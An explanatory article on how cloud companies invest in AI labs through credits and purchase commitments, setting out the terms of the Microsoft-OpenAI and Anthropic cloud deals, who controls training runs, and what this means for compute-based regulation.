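# Who controls an AI training run paid for with a cloud investor's credits

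## What is a cloud-credit deal, and why do regulators watch training compute?

A cloud-credit deal is an investment in which a cloud company pays for its stake in an AI developer partly or wholly with computing. The developer (a *lab*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) gives the company shares, or debt that can turn into shares, in return for *cloud credits*, which are prepaid rights to use that company's services and cannot be spent elsewhere. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are *cloud investors*, meaning that each has invested in labs to which it also sells computing. In other deals, the investor pays cash and the lab promises to spend it on the investor's cloud. The term *compute-for-equity deal* covers both kinds.

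Labs need the computing above all to develop new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). (An S-1 is the registration statement a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public.) The main step in developing a model is the *training run*, the computation that produces the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. A run includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data, and the reinforcement learning that follows.

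*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Chip specifications give a speed in operations per second rather than a total, and readers of the policy literature often have to check whether a figure is a total or a speed.

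### One run from start to finish

Suppose a cloud company agrees to invest $1 billion in an AI lab, all of it in credits. In exchange, the lab issues shares or a *convertible note*, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. A second contract, for cloud services, sets the price at which the lab uses up the credits. That price matters as much as the amount invested, since $1 billion buys twice as much computing at half the hourly rate. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, studied the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says that some discounts for partner labs were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones.

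The cloud company then adds $1 billion in credits to the lab's account without transferring any money. The lab still has to reserve machines, for example 20,000 networked AI chips for 100 days. It competes for them with the cloud company's other customers and perhaps with the cloud company's own AI teams, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build models.

When the chips are ready, the lab's engineers log in remotely, upload their code and data, and start the run. They chose the model's design and training data, and they decide whether to stop, restart or extend the run. The cloud company's staff keep the power, cooling and network running and replace chips that fail. Over 100 days the run takes 48 million chip-hours, which at $2.50 an hour uses $120 million of the credits. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that speed, the training compute is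 about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The cloud company stores the finished weights, and the lab pays for this storage in credits too. The lab releases the model through its own service, the cloud company's platform, or both. The lab has $880 million of credits left for more runs, failed experiments, or *inference* (running a finished model for its users). The FTC staff found that labs in the real partnerships could likewise put committed money towards training, inference or storage. The investor finances a pool of computing, and the lab decides how much of it to use for training.

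Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, followed much of this pattern. OpenAI agreed to build its products exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The deal included so many Azure credits that Microsoft earned barely any revenue from OpenAI as an Azure customer, according to internal data viewed by The Information, a technology news site.

### Credits, or cash with a promise attached

Now suppose the cloud company wires $1 billion in cash and the lab signs a *purchase commitment*, a promise to spend at least a stated sum on that company's cloud, often whether or not it uses the capacity. An FTC blog post published alongside the agency's report describes labs agreeing to spend "a significant and set amount of investment money" this way. As the lab trains, it returns the cash by paying the cloud company's invoices. Once it has spent the $1 billion, in both versions of the deal the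 lab has used the computing and the cloud company holds the shares. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and conclude that, to a significant extent, the cloud company is investing by providing computing.

In either version, the stake may also cost the investor less than the headline sum. If the cloud company spends $600 million to provide $1 billion of computing at contract prices, it has in effect bought its shares for $600 million. This saving shrinks when chips are scarce, because the company could have sold the same hours to other customers.

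One cloud company has said publicly that its investment and the lab's cloud commitment are separate matters, negotiated by separate teams. But internal documents that FTC staff read suggest the two were linked at more than one company. In one document, a list of strategic reasons for the partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

The first difference between cash and credits is what the lab can use them for. In an emergency, a lab can pay salaries or a rival supplier with cash but not with credits. An investor that releases credits in stages can also withhold the rest. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that much of Microsoft's funding took the form of cloud compute purchases, divided into tranches, and that this gave Microsoft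 significant leverage over what happened next.

Credits and purchase commitments also differ when capacity goes unused. A lab that leaves credits unspent loses something it has already paid for in shares, while a lab that falls short of a purchase commitment can owe money. Anthropic, for example, must pay the difference under its Google and Amazon agreements, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Under a purchase commitment, the cloud company earns the money only as it delivers capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft agreement that Microsoft has not delivered (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

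The comparison with a credit depends most on size, and it works when the commitment is about as large as the investment. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal in which Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade. Most of that $100 billion has to come from customers, lenders or other investors, so the arrangement as a whole is not a credit.

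One deal very close to a pure credit still exists, with a chip company as the investor. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept notes in place of the quarterly rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the contract: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

### Five meanings of control

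"Who controls the run?" has at least five answers, because control can mean five different things. In the invented deal, the cloud company took non-voting shares, and the contract gives it some say over where the model appears.

| Meaning of control | What it allows or brings | Who has it in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning the machines | Shutting users out; deciding who gets the chips next | The cloud company |
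| Directing the jobs | Choosing the data and code; starting and stopping the run | The lab's engineers and managers |
| Holding contractual vetoes | Blocking or delaying named steps, such as a move to another cloud | The cloud company, as far as the contract goes |
| Holding votes | Electing directors, who appoint the managers | The founders and other voting shareholders |
| Bearing the financial gain or loss | Profiting if the model sells; losing if it fails | All shareholders, the cloud company included |

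*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. The owner can therefore end a training run, but would need the lab's staff or their code to make the run produce a different model. Cloud companies are usually the owners. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, names Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners of Nvidia computing. This may be changing. Under Broadcom's lease, the owner is a chip company, and Anthropic plans data centres of its own, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

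Vetoes and similar rights tend to apply before a training run starts or after it finishes. In at least one of the partnerships that the FTC staff studied, the lab in effect had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own service, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Such a term limits what the lab may do with a model after training, without restricting the training itself.

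Voting rights can be entirely separate from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a structure for its stock market listing in which Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. A single Class F share, owned by a company the co-founders organised, has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board.

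A cloud investor can gain a lot even with few or no votes. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and has generated more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology*. A cloud investor can also limit its losses in a way other shareholders can't, at least in principle. One cloud company noted in internal documents reviewed by FTC staff that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

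### Why compute attracts regulators

The owner's power to shut users out is also one of the main reasons governments take an interest in these machines. *Compute-based governance* means overseeing AI development through rules based on access to computing power or the amount used. Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for it by comparing computing power with the other ingredients of a model, data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or a piece of code can copy it again for almost nothing, but a chip exists in one place, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies it.

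Large clusters are also hard to hide. In 2024 a leading cluster already contained tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, in a building that could cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding the building does not reveal which models it hosts. To learn that, a regulator needs the data centre's owner to monitor its users and report on them, so the cloud company is the regulator's natural source of this information.

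Computing is also easy to count. An inspector can count a cluster's chips and look up their speed to work out its capacity, then check a lab's stated training compute against that figure. In the invented run, anyone who knows the lab had 20,000 chips for 100 days can work out that a claim of 10^24 FLOP is far too low. Finally, few firms supply the hardware, so a government can reach much of frontier AI through a small number of companies. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics chips, one Taiwanese company (TSMC) made most of the advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies dominated cloud computing.

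The paper also names weaknesses: better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, some narrow models are dangerous at small scale, and rules give people reasons to evade them. The first has become pressing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply noted that the largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Even so, the size of a single training run is now a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it was in 2024.

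Regulators can still learn a good deal about a lab from its total computing, which Kaplan himself thinks may be the most important resource in AI research. Newer proposals therefore count all of it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every company to log each workload in chip-hours and publish how much goes to research and how much to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Both use the lab's records, which a cloud company could in principle confirm from its metering data.

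Three regulatory tools depend on this reasoning, and a cloud investor complicates each of them. A *know-your-customer (KYC) rule* requires a cloud provider to identify its customers and, in some versions, to check or report what they do. The rule makes the owner of the machines monitor whoever directs the jobs, and it works best when the owner has nothing to lose by reporting. In a credit deal, the owner holds shares in the customer, so reporting the customer could hurt the owner's investment.

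A *reporting threshold* is a level of training compute, cost or revenue above which a developer has legal duties. A run's FLOP count is the same however the lab pays, but its cost depends on how it is measured. The hypothetical run cost $120 million at the contract price, more at the list price, and nothing in cash.

The last tool is the *assignment of responsibility*, the rules that determine who must prevent harm from a model and who pays for it afterwards. Someone injured by the hypothetical lab's model could sue the lab, which chose the data and started the training run. They might also try to sue the cloud company, which owned the machines, holds a stake in the lab and may have sold them access to the model.

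## What have cloud companies put into AI labs, and what have the labs promised in return?

Cloud companies now invest mainly cash in the largest AI labs, and the labs promise to buy far more computing than that cash would pay for. Credits made up much of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI and, reportedly, almost half of Alibaba's investment in the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The investments in Anthropic include no disclosed credits, although some of the money arrives only as the computing is delivered.

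Anthropic's terms are the best documented, because a company that sells shares to the public has to file its main contracts. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but no prospectus was public by early December. The terms of its deals are known from announcements, press reports and its investors' filings.

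| Investor | Lab | Sum | Form | Stake | Purchase commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13bn promised since 2019, $11.6bn of it paid by September 2025 | Credits and cash; split undisclosed | About 27% in October 2025 | A further $250bn, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15bn, then $35bn on conditions (2026) | Money for shares; no credits disclosed | Undisclosed | $38bn, enlarged by $100bn |
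| Amazon | Anthropic | $18bn by June 2026; up to $15bn more | $8bn in convertible notes, $10bn in non-voting shares | 14.6%, plus unconverted notes | At least $110.0bn, to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | $10bn in November 2026, on top of earlier investments; $30bn of funding can depend on revenue | Non-voting shares and a note agreement; no credits disclosed | 13.4% | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 |
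| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5bn agreed in 2025; $1bn of shares bought in November 2026 | Money for shares; no credits disclosed | 0.09% from the November purchase | At least $47.2bn, to June 2033 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10bn agreed in 2025; $10bn of shares bought in November 2026 | Money for shares | 0.91% from the November purchase | None to Nvidia itself; Anthropic rents its chips through cloud companies |
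| Alibaba | Moonshot AI | About $0.8bn in the year to March 2024 | Shares; reportedly almost half paid in credits | About 36% at the time | Undisclosed |

### Early credits, later cash

Microsoft reports a total funding commitment to OpenAI of $13 billion in its filings but does not divide it into credits and cash. Much of the first $1 billion, in 2019, came as Azure credits, and Albergotti's account suggests that much of the $10 billion agreed in 2023 also came as computing. Credits therefore probably make up a large share of the total, but nobody outside the two companies can calculate how large.

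When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's $13 billion investment would cover about 5% of that new commitment.

In February 2026 Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid at once and $35 billion when certain conditions were met. OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, by $100 billion over eight years. It also committed to using about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (Data-centre capacity is often measured by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, its investment would equal about 36% of the $138 billion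 in cloud contracts, making this deal considerably more circular than Microsoft's 2025 deal. At the $852 billion valuation reported by CBS News, $50 billion would buy about 6% of OpenAI.

Alibaba's investment in Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, is the closest to the hypothetical deal in the previous section. Alibaba paid about $800 million for about 36% of the lab, according to its annual report for the year to March 2024. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that almost half of that was credits for Alibaba's cloud, which would be a little under $400 million. Moonshot has raised more money since, so Alibaba's percentage has probably fallen.

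OpenAI in 2019 and Moonshot in 2024 were young labs with little revenue. Such a lab would spend most of its money on computing anyway, so credits restrict it less than they would an established company with several suppliers and thousands of staff to pay. This may partly explain why credits have become less common in the biggest deals. Scale is another reason, since few investors would accept, and few labs would want, a single prepaid account worth tens of billions of dollars.

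### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's first prospectus listed minimum spending with three cloud investors that totaled $269.4 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Within a month, the amendment of 2 November raised Google's figure and the final prospectus raised Microsoft's, according to the newsletter issue *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). With the latest figure for each investor, the total is $278.5 billion.

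| Cloud company | Minimum in October 2026 | Latest minimum | Period | Average a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $114.5bn | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | $47.2bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1bn |

Having to make up a shortfall could be expensive. If Anthropic had spent only $80 billion with AWS by April 2036, it would owe Amazon up to $30 billion more for computing it never used.

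Anthropic has few grounds for ending these contracts early. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it, Sean reports. It can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it can end the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it. Anthropic can't end either contract because demand falls for Claude, its family of models, or because it decides to train less. If it stopped a training run because it judged the model dangerous, or because a government told it to, it would probably keep paying for the machines. It could still use them to serve customers or for other research, but a pause would save it less money than it would save a lab that rented by the hour.

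The minimums also affect where a run takes place. Until Anthropic reaches its minimum with a cloud company, another hour on that company's chips costs little or nothing extra, because Anthropic would owe the money anyway. An hour at a supplier with no minimum is a new expense. Anthropic has some protection because it can use several kinds of chips. The prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, describes computing managed "as a single, fungible pool" across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A commitment of the same size would tie a lab far more closely to its supplier if the lab's code ran on only one kind of chip.

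The public documents show that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, but a regulator with only those documents could not work out how many chip-hours that buys. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each pod of chips and the capacity units in Amazon's agreement in the filed exhibits, under a rule that lets companies withhold details they treat as confidential and not material.

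Earlier press figures for these obligations were unreliable. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed a report in May that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. The firm minimum is much smaller and runs for more than seven years. Sean notes that Anthropic also expects to take further capacity on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this out of its table of obligations. Adding it would bring the Google total to roughly $246 billion to $271 billion. The Microsoft commitment has also grown from the $30 billion that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives for its announcement in November 2025.

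Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments totalled $895.4 billion in the amended filing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The three cloud investors account for a little under a third. Much of the rest goes to chip lessors, smaller data-centre companies and SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX.

Anthropic can clearly afford these commitments in the short term. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from 30 September. Sean compares this with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held before its listing, which raised another $117.6 billion before fees. In the longer term, its ability to pay depends on customers, who have committed to much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8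 billion of future revenue in June 2026. Third-quarter revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but computing costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion. If growth slowed sharply, the minimum payments would take a rising share of Anthropic's revenue and leave less for training on other providers' machines.

### How the investors' money arrives

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes. In the second quarter of 2026, it bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is wound up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) took these figures from Amazon's quarterly report, which also shows $15 billion still available to Anthropic under a $20 billion facility.

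Amazon releases that facility in steps of $5 billion as capacity milestones are met. It apparently paid no further step between July and September, since it valued its preferred shares at $92.5 billion at both the start and the end of the quarter. The milestones make this cash somewhat like a credit, because each step falls due as more of Amazon's chips come into use, and so as Anthropic's bills from Amazon go up. Anthropic can spend the money anywhere, but it gets nothing if the capacity, much of which Amazon builds, does not materialise. Axios puts the planned total at up to five gigawatts. Amazon expected nearly one gigawatt of that by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

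Google can instead make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, Rijo reports, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. Anthropic could meet a revenue target without using Google's computers, so this funding is tied less closely to cloud spending than Amazon's facility is. A revenue target could still influence how a lab divides its chips between training and serving customers. Serving customers brings in revenue at once, while a training run brings it in months later if it succeeds, so a lab just short of a target would have a reason to favour customers.

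Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and used all of it. EconoTimes reports that this reduced what Google would provide under a linked financing agreement, so the $10 billion partly replaced later funding. Six other suppliers bought shares in the same private sale. Nvidia paid $10 billion, the chip designer AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million.

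It is unclear how Microsoft's and Nvidia's purchases relate to the sums they promised in November 2025. Cape Fear Advisors links the $10 billion from Nvidia to Nvidia's earlier promise of up to $10 billion, but says this link is its own inference. AllMind, quoting Anthropic, reports that "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money had already arrived in February 2026. If both are right, Nvidia has invested more than it first promised.

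Ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, its largest cloud investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from the final prospectus that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and the extra shares the banks later bought reduce both by about a tenth of a percentage point. Amazon's figure is above its cap probably because the cap uses a broader count of shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which lies between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued every share it has promised.

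The cap limits how many shares Amazon can hold at any one time more than it limits Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic's success. Amazon's remaining notes, with a face value of $6.2 billion, convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. The cap allowed only 293 million of those shares to be issued at the listing. The notes for the rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any that have not converted when they mature. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6% of the company.

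The unpaid instalments matter less since Anthropic's listing. In November 2023 OpenAI depended on money that Microsoft had promised but mostly not yet delivered. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from its suppliers. Google and Microsoft together paid $11 billion of that $117.6 billion, or about 9%. Anthropic could start its next several training runs without the $15 billion that Amazon has yet to pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now matter to those runs mainly because they supply the machines.

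### One bargain or two?

The FTC staff used internal documents to show that investment and cloud spending were linked, although one company publicly claimed they were separate. Anthropic's exhibits show the same link in signed contracts, at least for some suppliers.

The clearest case is Broadcom's offer to accept notes instead of rent, up to a total of $42 billion. Cape Fear Advisors puts that rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover about a third of it. Unlike a credit, a note is a loan, and an expensive one. Interest is 9% a year in normal conditions and 13% in what the agreement calls a breach period, and it is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Anthropic does not seem to have used the facility by the end of September, since every note then outstanding was Amazon's (Cape Fear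 Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026).

AMD's share purchase is also directly linked to a supply contract. It fulfils part of a promise to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, which AMD made as part of a hardware supply agreement signed in July. Amazon's facility is linked to supply through its capacity milestones. It would be hard to argue that the investment and the supply contract are unrelated in these three deals. That argument is easier to make for Google's deal, which has revenue targets, and for Microsoft's $1 billion, which bought shares at the same price the public paid.

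The phrase "circular spending" fits the early years of these contracts better than the later ones. The $10 billion that Amazon invested in the second quarter of 2026 equals about 11 months of Anthropic's average minimum payments to AWS. Google's $10 billion equals about seven months of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Over the full term, even if Amazon pays out its whole facility, it will have invested $33 billion against at least $110 billion in purchases, which makes it an ordinary supplier for the remaining 70%.

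Anthropic also pays cloud companies a fee when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. These sales supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. So part of the revenue Anthropic uses to pay for Amazon's computers has come from sales through Amazon's marketplace.

A supplier can also sell its stake without losing the cloud contract. The shares that suppliers bought in November carry no lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after a listing, although securities law restricts their resale. Shares in the non-voting class generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Microsoft could therefore sell its November shares and still collect $47.2 billion under the cloud contract. The sale would not give Anthropic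 the right to end the contract.

The documents that the FTC staff read also suggest that a cloud company risks little by building the capacity, since it can resell or reuse it if the lab fails. How far that reasoning still holds depends on the size of the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each supply commitment with the supplier's own revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
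| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could absorb the loss of Anthropic as a customer, and they have other customers and their own AI teams to use the machines. Nscale, a young data-centre company, could not absorb such a loss. Even for Amazon, the argument that it could resell the capacity has weakened since the FTC staff read those documents. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of AWS's $578 billion order backlog in September 2026. If Anthropic failed, it would probably be during a general slump in demand for AI, when other labs would also be short of money. Any buyer of Trainium capacity would also have to be willing to run its code on Amazon's chips.

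Investors can trace these links only partly through company filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their filings. Alphabet's filings describe Anthropic as "a private company". Anthropic uses voting securities to define who belongs in its prospectus's sections on major holders and related parties, so its largest investor-suppliers, whose shares have no votes, fall outside them.

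### A supplier that either side can leave

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is a large computing deal without these ties. SpaceXAI has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, and it builds models that compete with Claude. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, SpaceX's prospectus lists a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. After an initial period, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

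That clause makes the headline value unreliable. Rijo found up to $120.5 billion of SpaceXAI capacity in Anthropic's October prospectus. Three years at the monthly price would cost only $45 billion, so the arrangement has evidently grown. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion pledged to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. The October figures add up to that total only if they include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. If the 90-day clause also covers the larger amount, Anthropic could decide not to spend almost a third of the total. On the original terms, three months' notice to SpaceXAI would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, whereas to leave Amazon early without a breach, it could owe the unspent part of $110 billion.

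The right to leave is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceXAI can end the agreement too. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The investors' contracts may be longer partly because they own shares, but the need to build new capacity probably matters too. Amazon still has to build most of its five gigawatts, and a supplier that builds for one customer will want that customer to stay.

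Ninety days' notice can be shorter than a training run. The run described in the previous section took 100 days, so if SpaceXAI gave notice on the first day, it could take back the machines with ten days still to go. Labs save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so Anthropic could resume from the latest copy, but it would need to find thousands of networked chips elsewhere at short notice. If those chips were of a different kind, its engineers would have to adapt the code first.

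## What can a cloud investor make a lab do, and what has it done?

The terms known so far give cloud investors a good deal of say over where a lab runs and sells its models, and very little over what it trains. The evidence is uneven. The fullest record concerns Microsoft and OpenAI, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority read their contracts and internal messages. It published its findings in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but blacked out many details at the companies' request.

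FTC staff also read documents about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but they mostly withheld the names. Still, they studied only three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's, so any term they found in "multiple" partnerships must have appeared in at least one of Anthropic's. The companies supplied these documents up to September 2024, well before Anthropic agreed to the minimum payments it now owes.

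### Votes and board seats

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights over it. Under its 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could appoint a director to the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. Microsoft kept some vetoes, mostly of the kind that investors commonly get to protect their money. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, which gave Microsoft an informal link to OpenAI.

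On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors did not consult Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Late on 19 November, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day a large majority of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of 21 November that it would hire any of them, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

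Microsoft cast no vote in those five days. The CMA found that Microsoft's executives had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior OpenAI staff. Microsoft contributed a job offer that people believed. Few other employers could have given several hundred AI researchers the computers to continue their work, and Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Asked at the time what would happen if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in part, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

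The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also attributed much of his return to OpenAI's staff and executives. It found that Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors through Altman, but that this influence was not decisive. So an independent board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investor, but it couldn't keep him out once the staff could leave for jobs elsewhere. The dispute was about who ran OpenAI, and nothing in the CMA's published findings suggests that Microsoft used it to change what OpenAI was training.

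In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, but it gave up that right in July 2024. FTC staff found weaker rights elsewhere. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff said companies had used such rights to varying degrees.

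### Anthropic's shares without votes

Anthropic has kept its cloud investors out of its elections by giving them a separate class of share. Anthropic describes five classes in the amended prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
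| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The exception for votes required by law is narrow. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a class of shareholders generally gets a vote on changes that would damage its rights. Amazon could therefore vote against such changes to its shares, but it couldn't use this right to oppose a training run.

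Ordinary votes would not help the investors much either. The founders' Class F share leaves 49.9% of the general votes for everyone else. If Class N shares voted like Class A shares, Amazon's 14.6% of the company would carry about 7.3% of the votes and Google's 13.4% about 6.7%. The founders, if they agreed among themselves, could still outvote Amazon, Google and every public shareholder combined.

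The founders' majority does not extend to the directors whom the trust elects. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Ordinarily, a board with a majority chosen by the trust would decide whether to replace the chief executive. It is less clear how independent the trust is from the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Whether or not the trust is independent, the cloud investors have no part in these decisions.

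OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal either. If Anthropic's board ever dismissed its chief executive against the staff's wishes, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each offer the staff jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. But the staff might split up among them, so no single investor could count on hiring the whole team.

### Exclusivity, and how OpenAI got out of it

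Microsoft's strongest written power over OpenAI's training was the right to be its only cloud provider. Under the 2023 agreements, OpenAI had to run everything, including its research, on Azure. The agreements also required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy the capacity.

OpenAI soon needed more computing power, and by 2024 it and Microsoft had to negotiate further agreements. In October of that year, The Information reported complaints from OpenAI's leaders that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. Exclusivity hurts a lab most in a shortage, because the lab has to wait for its only permitted supplier or persuade that supplier to waive its rights.

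In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It accepted a *right of first refusal* over new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. If OpenAI wanted 100,000 more chips and Microsoft was willing to supply 60,000, OpenAI could get the other 40,000 from someone else. Microsoft also granted waivers that let OpenAI build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. The waivers made possible Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

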